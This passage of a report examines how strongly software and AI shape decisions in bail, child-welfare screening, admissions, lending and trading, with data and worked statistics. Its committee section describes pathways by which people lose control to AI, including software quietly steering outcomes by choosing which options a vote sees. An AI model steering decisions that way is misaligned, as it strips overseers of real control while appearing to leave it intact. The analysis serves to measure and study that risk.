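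*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges decided these cases from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the recommendations. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the assessment, they demanded cash bail where the recommendation was release, compared with 46.1% of all cases decided with it. Overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%. Agreement rates in the two trials were nearly 30 points apart, but the software changed both by about six points.

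Trials also have weaknesses. A judge who sees the printout in half of all cases may learn what leads to a favorable rating and apply that to the other half, which would make the estimated effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges with various biases on the Dane County data to examine how much a trial's design can change its result.

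The formula for influence requires swapping outputs, which raises an ethical problem because someone has to get a worse score than they should. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* by building two equally accurate models for a selective American university. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. On average, a more favourable score made no meaningful difference to the chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely.

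Of these designs, this one is the closest to the definition of influence, and its estimate is roughly zero. That result may not apply elsewhere, because the university used no score as a threshold and officers also read essays and recommendation letters. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of having a score at all, since every application had one. For example, officers could use the score to choose which files to read first.

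### The hotline that displayed wrong scores

Software faults sometimes create experiments that would be unethical to run deliberately. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to send an investigator when someone reports possible abuse or neglect of a child. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that searches official records and displays a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool scores each child in the report with two models, one predicting whether the child will be removed from home and the other whether someone will report the child again, and displays the highest score. If the removal score reaches 18, the tool also displays a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

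The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, partly because database queries were wrongly returning zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the ones on the screen, using data from January 2015 to December 2017. The tool's coverage was 92.5%, meaning that it displayed a score for that share of reports. The paper excluded reports without a displayed score, reports that the law required workers to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802.

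The tool changed which reports the workers investigated, but not how many. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow. Among reports whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers investigated 66% of the reports that displayed the label, including 57% of those where the label was wrong. The rate for correctly labelled reports must therefore have been above 66%.

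The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second, so the workers seem to have picked up real signs of risk. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

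The gap between 66% and 57% measures how well workers detected errors, not how much the score influenced them. Measuring the influence of a wrong label would require comparing reports that had one with similar reports that had no label, which De-Arteaga and colleagues don't do. For the most serious reports, the constant rate of investigation suggests that the score had very little influence. This is hard to reconcile with the jump from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. The tool may have prompted workers to look harder at family records generally, in which case it changed their decisions through something other than the score.

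De-Arteaga and colleagues qualify their result. The workers could still open the correct records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so a recruit who had only ever worked with the score might miss more errors. Many of the errors were small, and some of the mismatches weren't errors, because facts about a family, such as who the alleged perpetrator is, can change after the call. They also cite earlier evidence from Maryland, where people had miscalculated sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, and to discount those that were mistakenly high.

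### RAND's coalitions

The measures so far assume one person and one program. Boards and committees are harder to measure because a member can be outvoted. Moon and Boudreaux built their mathematical model for groups, using social choice theory. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can secure an outcome by agreeing on it, whatever everyone else wants, and *minimal* if it would lose that power without any one of its members. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether they consist of people or AI systems.

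Suppose a committee of Ana, Ben and Chloe decides by majority vote which project a bank will fund. Any two of them can decide the outcome by voting the same way.

| Arrangement | Minimal decisive coalitions | Size | Who is in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people vote | Ana + Ben, Ana + Chloe, Ben + Chloe | 2 | People only |
| Software takes Chloe's seat | Ana + Ben, Ana + software, Ben + software | 2 | Software in two of the three |
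| Software decides and the people advise | Software | 1 | Software only |
| Three people vote on options that software selects | Ana + Ben, Ana + Chloe, Ben + Chloe | 2 | People only |

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose control. Chloe losing her seat is *human disenfranchisement*, and software getting a vote is *AI enfranchisement*. The third row of the table is an example of the end state in their model, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. To recognise this state, one has to check who is in the coalition as well as count the coalitions. If the bank required Ana, Ben and Chloe to agree unanimously, they would also form a single minimal coalition, but software would have no power.

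The last row is the third pathway, *agenda control*, in which software chooses the options that people see. Suppose there are three projects, P, Q and R, and the software puts two of them to the vote. From most to least preferred, Ana ranks them P, Q, R, Ben ranks them Q, R, P, and Chloe ranks them R, P, Q. If the software offers P and Q, Ana and Chloe choose P. If it offers Q and R, Ana and Ben choose Q, and if it offers P and R, Ben and Chloe choose R. The software can therefore produce any of the three results without casting a vote, while the coalitions look the same as they did before it was introduced. It could produce fewer results if the members' preferences were more alike, because a project that loses to both of the others can never win.

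One fix is to count a coalition as decisive only if it can secure any project the bank could have funded, including those the software left out. Since no two members could secure the missing project, no pair would count as decisive, and the measure would reflect the loss of control. But the bank would need a record of every option the software discarded.

Seats and voting rules are easier to find because they are usually written down. The model would also need data on who can block or reverse a decision in practice, and on how independently of software the members vote. The underwriter at Bank B is formally a decisive coalition of one, but she follows the recommendation 95% of the time. The coalition metrics therefore need a measure of the software's influence on each member before they can describe a real committee. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to design evaluations that cover all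 of these routes, and Boudreaux says they are now developing "agency audits" for new AI models.

### Do reviewers defer or catch errors?

Cases in Moon and Boudreaux's third row are rare in courts and welfare offices, where a person nearly always makes the final decision. People have long disagreed about whether that person's review is worth anything.

Laboratory experiments give good reason to doubt that people check software closely enough. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes an experiment in which a system that diagnosed faults worked well for a while and then gave bad advice. Every participant failed, to some extent, to check the system closely enough. Lee and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

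Kentucky's judges also deferred to the recommendation when it gave them no new information. Albright examined people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors at all. A judge could see at once that they were low-risk, yet the new recommendation still raised the share released without money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from blame, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the law recommended release. This fits the size of the effect better than the idea that judges thought the formula used information they didn't have.

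Elections may have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that just before a contested election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. They could have been deferring to the software or trying to look tough to voters, since both lead to detention. Either way, a measurement of the software's influence taken just before an election might be wrong soon after it.

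The optimists' best evidence comes from the Allegheny hotline. Lee and colleagues cite later research there which found that the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated would have been 20% with the algorithm alone, and that workers' judgement narrowed it to 9%. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the formula in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. The judge was right to override the formula fairly often, but was no more accurate with its printout than without it.

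People can override software often without improving its decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time and an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. Overriding at random would have added three errors for each one corrected. The participants did slightly better, which implies that they were less than 1.5 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Overrides can also be unfair. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation with a harsher decision more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

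*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges often override the scores, and that there is little evidence on when overriding helps. The estimates from Kentucky and Wisconsin are roughly 0.05 to 0.15, far below the 0.90 for the underwriters at Bank B.

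Those numbers may not hold for everyone who reviews a recommendation. The judges and call workers had their own information and some experience of deciding without the software, and the admissions officers had whole files to read. None of these studies covers a clerk who spends ten seconds on each file and has to justify every override to a manager. Such a clerk could be much closer to Bank B.

Her employer could find out by hiding the recommendation on a random half of her files, but it would need many files. At the invented lender, hiding the recommendation would lower agreement from 95% to 93%. With 500 files in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so the result would be hard to tell from chance. With 5,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points.

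## Lending

American mortgage lenders must report both what their software recommended on an application and what they decided, so mortgage data are unusually good for measuring how often the two agree. Data on online personal loans are better for measuring full automation, because at least one large company publishes a figure for it every quarter, but neither source measures how much software influences lenders' decisions.

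### The path of a mortgage application

A borrower usually begins by contacting a lender, or a broker who deals with several lenders. A loan officer, or an algorithm if the borrower is online, suggests a type of loan and quickly checks the borrower's credit score and stated income and savings. People with low scores may give up at this point. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, compared the number of credit checks for mortgages with formal applications in mid-2020, and found far fewer applications per check among borrowers with low scores. Denial rates leave out people who give up before applying, although a credit score probably helped to turn them away.

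A borrower who continues submits a formal application with pay stubs, tax returns and bank statements. The loan officer helps with the paperwork but has no say in the credit decision. The lender enters the details into an *automated underwriting system*, a program that estimates the risk of default and checks the loan against the rules of the lending programme. The lender also sends the documents to a separate underwriting department.

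The institutions behind the lending programmes run the three main systems. Fannie Mae runs Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac runs Loan Product Advisor. Both are companies under government control that buy mortgages from lenders. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small deposits or low credit scores, runs the TOTAL scorecard. Even among loans still on the original lender's books at the end of the year, 77% had gone through an automated system.

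Fannie Mae publishes the list of factors Desktop Underwriter considers, but not the formula. The list includes missed payments, debt payments as a share of income, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and cash reserves. The systems are not allowed to use race, or stand-ins for it such as the applicant's neighbourhood.

Each system checks whether the risk is low enough and whether the loan is eligible for the programme. Bhutta and colleagues treat any result other than a pass on both checks as a recommendation to deny, so a safe borrower whose loan breaks a programme rule is grouped with a risky one.

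The recommendation doesn't bind the lender. An underwriter makes the final decision, which also depends on checks of the applicant's income, savings and job and on an appraisal of the home. The underwriter must also apply any *overlays*, which are requirements the lender adds to those in the software. Since a person acts on every application that follows this path, the share of fully automated decisions should be close to zero, but Bhutta and colleagues give no figure for it. Some online lenders automate more of the process than others.

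Coverage is high. In 2018 and 2019, 88% of applications for the most typical kind of mortgage (a 30-year fixed-rate loan on a house the borrower will live in) went through one of the three main systems, and another 4% went through some other system. Lenders reported no automated system for 42% of applications for jumbo loans, which are too large for the government programmes, so coverage would be somewhat lower if applications were weighted by loan amount. However, an application that skipped the underwriting system may still have had a credit score, which alone counts as coverage.

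### Nine million applications

The main analysis by Bhutta and colleagues covers 8,975,213 applications from those two years. It leaves out jumbo loans, applications that borrowers withdrew or never finished, and any that didn't go through one of the three main systems. The software recommended against 6% of the applications and lenders denied 10%. The lender's decision differed from the software's recommendation in 9% of cases.

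The denial rate was about 7% when the software had accepted the application and about 60% when it hadn't. Applying these rates to the number of applications in each group gives the following picture for a typical 1,000:

| | Software accepted | Software did not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender approved | 871 | 25 | 896 |
| Lender denied | 65 | 39 | 104 |
| **Total** | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

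The agreement rate is (871 + 39) / 1,000 = 91%. A program that accepted every application unread would have scored 90%.

The software had recommended denial in only 39 of the 104 applications denied in 2018, or about 37%, so most rejected applicants had passed the automated system. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.42. That is almost the same as the figure for the Dane County judge who saw the bail score, even though the judge's raw agreement rate was only 75.5%.

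The software probably recommended fewer than 37% of all denials, because the nine million applications don't include those without a recommendation, which were very likely to be denied. A lender may not run an application through the system once it has spotted an obvious problem.

Lenders approved 93% of the applications that the software accepted and 40% of the others. As with the judges, this difference of 53 percentage points doesn't measure the software's influence. By the same reasoning as for the invented lender, the table shows only that the influence is between 0 and 0.91.

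Bhutta and colleagues had no need to narrow this down, since they were studying discrimination. They describe the two decisions with a pair of equations:

software's denial = g(X, u)

lender's denial = h(X*, u, w, r) + e

X stands for the facts in the dataset, such as the credit score and the ratio of debt payments to income. u stands for facts that the software had but the dataset lacks, such as cash reserves. X* is X after the lender has checked and perhaps corrected it. The lender may also consider other things that the software ignores (w) and, illegally, the applicant's race (r). e is human error. Each lender has its own version of h.

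The second equation omits the recommendation. According to a footnote, lenders may respond to it directly, but it is left out for simplicity because the software calculates it from X and u anyway. This is reasonable in a study of race, but the omission hides the software's influence, because an underwriter who copies the software would have the same h as one who reaches the same conclusions from the same documents.

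The equations help explain why a lender's decision may differ from the software's, and most of the reasons have little to do with an underwriter thinking the software is wrong.

### Denials after acceptance

Suppose a couple with sound finances apply to borrow $285,000 to buy a house for $300,000. The loan is 95% of the price, and the software accepts the application. Two weeks later an appraiser values the house at $270,000. The loan is now larger than the value of the house, so the lender denies it.

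The table would count this couple among the 65 applicants whom the software accepted and the lender denied, but the lender did not really overrule the software. The software accepted a loan on a $300,000 house, and it might well have recommended denial given the lower value. The same is true of an applicant who enters an income of $90,000 but can document only $70,000. In both cases, X* differs from X in the notation above.

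Bhutta and colleagues name failed verification and low appraisals as reasons for denial after acceptance, but don't report how many of the 65 cases involved them. If the software would have rejected 32 of the 65 on the corrected facts, agreement would rise only from 91% to 94%, but the share of denials that matched the software's result would rise from 37% to 68%, and kappa from 0.42 to about 0.68.

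Regulators should be able to get closer to the real number, because lenders must give at least one reason for every denial. The standard list includes problems with the collateral, failure to verify the applicant's information and an incomplete application. Lenders choose the reasons themselves, so one with something to hide could pick a convenient one. Even so, counting the stated reasons for the 65 would give a much better estimate than guessing.

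Overlays account for some of the rest. A lender might require a credit score of 640 where the software would accept 600. It may do this because it could have to buy the loan back or face a lawsuit if the borrower defaults, even when the government nominally guarantees the loan. An overlay is a rule that a manager wrote, and a second program may apply it, so some of the disagreement between software and lender could be between two programs. The industry calls any denial after acceptance a "high-side override", a term that suggests a sceptical underwriter.

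Overlays seem to matter a great deal. Bhutta and colleagues estimated how strict each lender was by comparing white applicants with the same software recommendation, credit score, debts, income and other recorded characteristics. The chance of denial was 13 percentage points higher at the strictest third of lenders than at the most lenient third, a gap larger than the average denial rate for the whole sample. Applicants to the strict lenders looked no riskier in their recorded characteristics or in the software's ratings. So a borrower the software had accepted could have very different odds of approval at different lenders.

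The strict lenders may have had good reasons for their extra requirements. Among 48 lenders matched to public data on the performance of their FHA loans and loans to military families, fewer of the strict lenders' borrowers fell 60 days behind within a year. Some of this advantage remained after adjusting for credit score, debts and deposit. The extra requirements apparently screened out risks that the software had missed or was set to accept. But because the comparison is between whole companies, it can't separate the effect of individual underwriters from the effect of the rules they were following.

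The 25 approvals that went against the software, or "low-side overrides," are the best sign in the data of people using their judgment. For example, an underwriter might overlook a problem in someone's credit history once the applicant has explained it. A failed check can't explain these approvals, though new information might explain a few, for instance if the applicant paid off a debt. Lenders approved about 40% of the applications that the software didn't accept, but the German bank in the SCHUFA case almost always refused an applicant with a low score.

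### Overrides and race

Who makes the final decision could also affect discrimination. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of about nine points before rounding. Letting the software decide would have left the gap about the same, since it recommended against 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants. But different applicants would have received loans, because lenders and the software disagreed about 15% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants.

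Most of the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants disappears when comparing people with the same software recommendation, credit score, debts, income, deposit and lender. Lenders still denied Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than similar white applicants. Alicia Munnell and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points in a comparable analysis in the early 1990s. Lenders' decisions to override the software, in both directions, contribute to the remaining gap, which was 1.8 points among applications the software accepted and 3 points among those it didn't.

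Bhutta and colleagues think that even 2 points overstates the discrimination, because the software has information that their data lack. It was 1.5 points more likely to recommend against Black applicants than against white ones who looked identical in the data, and since it can't take account of race, something else about their finances must have differed. The unexplained gap in lenders' decisions was also close to zero at the most lenient lenders and widest at the strict ones, which is consistent with tougher requirements on savings or job history causing it. The gap was wider at online lenders that automate more of the work, where it should have been smaller if prejudiced underwriters were the main cause.

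Lenders may still bear some responsibility. They often cited verification or incomplete paperwork as the reason for the extra denials of minority applicants, and a survey of people who got mortgages found that Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. A loan officer who is slow to help with documents can cause a denial that later looks like a routine failed check. This human influence would be very hard to detect by counting overrides.

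### What the mortgage data can't settle

All of these figures are from 2018 and 2019. Fannie Mae has changed Desktop Underwriter since then, for example by letting it consider whether applicants have paid their rent. Federal Reserve researchers made the count using a confidential version of the lenders' reports, so outsiders can't simply rerun it for a later year.

Fannie Mae could probably measure how much its own system influences lenders. It knows how close each application came to acceptance, so it could compare lenders' decisions on applications just above and just below the cutoff, as Albright did with bail scores in Kentucky. The difference might be large. A judge loses nothing directly by ignoring a bail recommendation, but a lender that ignores a mortgage recommendation may have to keep the risk, because the recommendation reflects the standards of the institution that would buy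 or insure the loan.

### Online personal loans

Upstart, an American company, runs an online marketplace for loans. Its AI models assess borrowers, while banks, credit unions and investors provide most of the money. According to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, 91% of the loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 were fully automated.

In its 2025 results, Upstart (2026) counts a personal loan as fully automated if nobody at the company was involved between the borrower's first request for a rate and the payment of the money. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, it measures automation only up to approval, because local rules and outside parties require people to act before the money is paid out. The definition covers Upstart's own staff, so work done by a bank or a car dealer could fall outside it.

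The denominator is loans made, of which there were 1,497,149 in 2025. Most people who asked for a rate never got that far. Only 19.4% of the requests that Upstart considered legitimate turned into loans, which implies about 7.7 million requests. Out of every 1,000:

| Result of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Loan with no human involvement by Upstart | 177 |
| Loan with some human involvement | 17 |
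| No loan | 806 |

The 91% is 177 of 194 loans, and it leaves out the other 806 requests. Some of those applicants will have been too risky for the software, some will have failed a check, and some will have received an offer and found a better one elsewhere. The fully automated share of all requests could be anywhere from 18%, if a person was involved in all 806, to 98%, if software alone handled them. It is probably much nearer 98%, because it would be odd to automate nine loans in ten and then pay staff to turn down millions of enquiries. But the published figure doesn't include any refusals, which matters to anyone concerned mainly with wrongful refusal.

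Upstart also changed what it counts as a loan in 2026, when it began including each withdrawal from Cash Line, a form of revolving credit. A customer who withdraws $200 five times adds five loans to the total, while a $100,000 home-equity line adds one. If software handles nearly all the withdrawals, the automated share could rise as Cash Line grows, without any change in how Upstart decides whom to lend to.

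The share of Upstart's loans made with no human involvement was 91% in 2024, in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. But the total number of loans more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 697,092 to 1,497,149. Loans with no human involvement rose from about 634,000 to 1.36 million, and loans with some involvement rose from about 63,000 to 135,000. The percentage doesn't show that Upstart's software made far more decisions, or that its staff were involved in more too.

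By coincidence, 91% is both the agreement rate for mortgages and the full automation rate at Upstart. A newspaper could easily report the two as the same finding, but they have almost opposite implications for influence:

| | US mortgages, 2018–19 | Upstart, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Applications that lenders decided | Loans made |
| Coverage | 88% by the three main systems | No figure, presumably all |
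| Full automation | No figure, presumably close to zero | 91% |
| Agreement rate | 91% of applications with a recommendation | No figure |
| Influence | Between 0 and 0.91 | Between 0.91 and 1 |

The 0.91 figure is an upper bound for mortgages but a lower bound for Upstart, where software alone decided 91% of the loans and may have influenced some of the remaining 9%.

The difference between the two kinds of lending probably has more to do with how much is left to check than with how well software can judge risk. An unsecured loan has no house to appraise, and Upstart uses AI to verify income and identity as well as to assess the borrower. Its figures for car and home-equity loans stop at approval because people still have work to do after that. Loan size also matters. The average Upstart loan in 2025 was about $7,350, while the average mortgage application in the nine million was for $253,000,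 so an hour of an underwriter's time costs far more relative to the size of the personal loan.

Credit cards and "buy now, pay later" loans, which split the price of a purchase into instalments, are likely to be at least as automated. Shoppers who choose instalments at an online checkout expect an answer within seconds, too fast for an underwriter to read a file. But Upstart advertises its automation to investors, so its 91% figure is weak evidence about how an ordinary bank handles credit card applications.

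### Surveys of firms

Surveys by regulators and universities reach many more lenders, but they count firms or use cases. The 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous.

The Bank also has a middle category, semi-autonomous systems, which make a range of decisions on their own but involve a person when a decision is critical or ambiguous. Its size is unclear. The Bank puts it at "24% of those", referring to the 55%, or 13% of all use cases. However, the 2% for full autonomy and another 2% for automation with "dynamic models" are shares of all use cases, so the 24% may have been meant the same way. The heading on the Bank's chart adds to the confusion by describing the numbers as percentages of firms.

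The semi-autonomous category matters because a system like Upstart's probably belongs in it. A lender might have ten AI use cases, nine of which help staff write letters and search documents. The tenth receives 100,000 loan applications a year, decides 91,000 by itself and refers 9,000 difficult ones to underwriters. In the survey, 10% of this lender's use cases would be semi-autonomous and none would be fully autonomous, even though software alone decided 91% of the applications. Another lender would give the same survey answers if its semi-autonomous system decided only 9,000 applications and referred 91,000.

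The share of lending decisions that software makes alone could be higher than 2%, because a system that refers even one decision in a thousand to a person might not count as fully autonomous.

Of the firms' materiality ratings, 62% were low, but the ratings don't show how many people the automation affects. The Bank of England lets firms consider both the number of customers and their own solvency, and a model that refuses small loans to 50,000 people would rate high for the number of customers but low for solvency. High ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking, so the consequential uses may be concentrated in the areas that handle customers' applications and claims. Retail banking accounted for 11% of all use cases, half as many as operations and IT.

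Adoption surveys are even further from a count of decisions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 organisations (352 financial firms, the rest regulators and AI vendors) in 151 jurisdictions. It found that 81% of the financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 54% had reached at least the pilot stage with AI for credit risk modelling. The 54% can include banks that are only testing a model on past applications.

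Only 54% of financial firms in the survey use AI to model credit risk, while automated systems assess nearly nine in ten typical American mortgages. These figures are compatible because some of the firms may not lend at all, and a lender that scores every applicant with an old-fashioned statistical scorecard may still answer that it has no AI. The 54% is therefore likely to be a serious underestimate of coverage by software of all kinds.

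When Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance researchers asked about the main risks of AI, 60% of financial firms cited the loss of human oversight, compared with 42% of regulators. Traditional firms were especially concerned. These surveys don't ask for the figures a firm would need to measure how much oversight it has lost.

The British survey would be far more useful if it also asked how many decisions each use case produced in the past year, and in how many of those a person acted before the outcome. Large lenders should be able to answer both questions. Upstart already publishes similar figures for the loans it makes, and mortgage lenders in the United States have reported the software's recommendation alongside the decision since 2018.

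## Financial trading

Buying a stock involves deciding what to hold, how much to hold, and when and where to execute the order, while the trader on the other side decides what price to quote. Software makes a large fraction of the execution and pricing decisions in stock and futures markets. It is much less clear how often software also chooses the investment, because most published figures count orders or trading volume, which don't show whether a person or a program made that choice.

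### One pension fund's order

*The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) covers 2.3 million orders for US stocks that 961 institutions sent to one large broker between 2012 and 2016. The average order was for $287,000, as when a portfolio manager at a pension fund decides to buy 5,740 shares in a manufacturer at about $50 each.

The manager has now decided what to hold and how much. At a quantitative fund, a statistical model might have made both choices. She enters the order into a system that checks it against the fund's rules and the law, and may combine it with her colleagues' orders for the same share.

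A trader at the fund then picks one of the broker's algorithms. He can set the start and end times, the highest price he will pay and the largest share of market volume the order may take up. Within those limits the algorithm works almost entirely on its own. It splits the purchase, which traders call the parent order, into small child orders, and chooses the price, timing and trading venue of each and whether other traders can see it. Splitting helps hide the size of the purchase from other traders, who would raise their prices if they knew a large buyer was waiting.

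The average parent order ran for 84 minutes and equalled 4.8% of the trading in the share during that time. The 2.3 million parent orders generated over 300 million child orders, about 130 each, and many of these child orders never led to a trade.

The seller may be a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell the same share all day and earns the gap between the two prices. Its program might offer to buy at $49.99 and sell at $50.01. When a child order buys 100 shares at $50.01, the program may raise both prices by a cent in case more buying follows, then try to buy 100 shares back. People wrote the program and limited how much it can lose, but no person approves each quote. The program can do this without estimating what the manufacturer will be worth in ten years.

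The execution algorithm affects what the pension fund pays. Beason and Wahal found that child orders priced to trade immediately moved market prices by about 0.02% within ten seconds, and that orders left waiting moved them by about 0.008%. But this effect is usually small compared with that of the manager's choice of what to buy. A poor algorithm that added 0.1% to the price would cost the fund $287, while a 20% fall in the manufacturer's shares would cost it $57,400.

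There are exceptions. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) mentions the broker Knight Capital, which lost $420 million in August 2012 because of a malfunctioning algorithm.

Funds are well placed to measure the influence of the software that executes their trades. According to Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. equity market trends 2025*, 36% of trading desks at institutional investors use an *algo wheel*, which automatically allocates orders among brokers' algorithms. If the wheel allocates orders at random, comparing the prices of the resulting trades shows how much the choice of algorithm matters, by the same logic as the bail trial in Dane County. This comparison doesn't measure how much software influenced the decision to buy.

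### Electronic trading and automated trading

A trade is electronic if it takes place on a computer system, even when a person typed in the order. It is automated only if software generated the order.

*Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) distinguishes automated trading from electronic trading as a whole. Haynes and Roberts work for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. They used transaction records from CME, a large exchange company, for November 2016 to October 2018. Summed across their product groups, 96% of volume was electronic, made up of automated orders (70%) and orders that people entered on the electronic platform (26%). The other 4% was traded off the platform. The automated share had been 65% over the previous two years.

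The automated share varied widely between products. Automated orders made up 84% of volume in currency futures, 56% in agricultural futures and 23% in dairy futures. In coal and electricity, nearly all trading took place off the electronic platform. The share also varied by type of trade. In the main S&P 500 contract, software generated 77% of ordinary volume but only 32% of the volume in spreads, which combine several contracts in one trade. Among the major products, the automated share fell only in a contract on the Nasdaq 100 share index, even as the contract's total volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts.

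The electronic share of trading can also fall, as it did for US government bonds in 2025. The DESK's *US Treasury e-trading declined in 2025* (2025) puts that share at 55% of Treasury volume, four percentage points lower than the year before. Electronic trading grew by 8%, but the whole market grew by 16%. Coalition Greenwich, which compiled the data, attributes the lower share to packages that combine Treasuries with swaps or futures, which traders arrange by voice because they are often more complex.

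Even the 55% does not measure automation, because it can include trades in which a fund's trader asks several dealers for prices on a screen and clicks on the best one. Software may have produced the dealers' quotes, but a person decided to buy the bond, chose the amount and accepted the price.

### Why the published shares disagree

Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed 253 traders at North American institutions between January and June 2025, and they reported putting nearly 40% of their US share trading through algorithms. The figure covers only these institutions' own trading, so it leaves out market makers and individuals. It may also miss some automation, because an institution can phone an order to a broker whose trader then uses an algorithm.

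The same company's later figure, for 2025, is 43%, according to Markets Media's *US Equities Trading Revenues Jumped in 2025* (2026). This one includes smart order routers, programs that choose which exchange gets an order. EU law excludes software that only routes orders from its definition of algorithmic trading, but Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that trading becomes algorithmic once software determines any other parameter of the order. The pension fund's purchase would qualify because software chose the timing, even though a person chose the share, the quantity and the maximum price.

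Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data* reports that about 63% of hedge funds in a 2025 survey used algorithms for more than half of the value they traded. The 63% is a share of the funds surveyed, not of the value they traded.

High-frequency trading is a narrower category. It covers programs that trade very fast, usually with the firm's own money, and hold positions only briefly. The pension fund's algorithm is not high-frequency trading, though the market maker's program may be. The usual European range of 24% to 43% comes from Bouveret and colleagues, economists at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), who studied 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013. They used two methods and three units of count:

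| High-frequency share, May 2013 | Value traded | Number of trades | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms whose main business is high-frequency trading | 24% | 30% | 58% |
| Any firm that changes or cancels orders quickly enough | 43% | 49% | 76% |

The top row omits high-frequency trading by investment banks, so Bouveret and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. Investment banks account for 22 of the 43 percentage points in the bottom row. That row is probably too high, because once a bank counts as a high-frequency trader in a stock, all its trading in that stock is included, even slower trades for clients. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* led with the largest of the six numbers.

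The claim that high-frequency trading makes up just over half of US volume is less well supported. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* gives no date or source for it. The article describes both this figure and the European range as the position "now", although the European data are from 2013. The consultancy TABB Group had put the American share at 56% by value in 2010, so the US figure could also be old. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading* quotes staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, calling the use of algorithms "pervasive".

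The 40% and the "just over half" are compatible. Suppose high-frequency firms do 50% of all trading, institutions 40% and individuals 10%. If institutions use algorithms for 40% of their trading, that adds 16 percentage points, and the automated share of the whole market is at least 66%.

That falls within the range of 60% to 73% often given for US shares, but the range is hard to trace. Cocksedge credits it to "a 2022 BIS Triennial Survey" and to estimates by JP Morgan and Bloomberg. The triennial survey by the Bank for International Settlements covers foreign exchange and privately traded derivatives, so it can't be the source of a figure for shares. The 60% may come from a JP Morgan note that Markets Media's *JPM* (2017) describes. In it, the analyst Marko Kolanovic estimated that passive and quantitative investing accounted for about 60% of stock trading, and people picking individual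 stocks for about 10%. The 73% matches a widely repeated estimate from 2009 of high-frequency firms' share of US equity volume.

If the range comes from those sources, it combines two different quantities measured eight years apart. Kolanovic was describing how investors choose their holdings, which doesn't determine how their trades are executed. A person can place an index fund's trades by hand, and an algorithm can execute a stock picker's order, as it did for the pension fund.

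Cocksedge's figure for futures, more than 70%, has better support. Timothy Massad, then chairman of the CFTC, gave the same figure in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading*, and it is close to the 70% that Haynes and Roberts counted later. But even within the CFTC, the share depends on whether trades or volume are counted. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* describes a count by another team there, which found that at least 70% of trades were automated in all of the eight markets except livestock. By volume, Haynes and Roberts found only 55% for grains and oilseeds. The periods may differ, but the gap suggests that automated trades in grain are smaller than manual ones.

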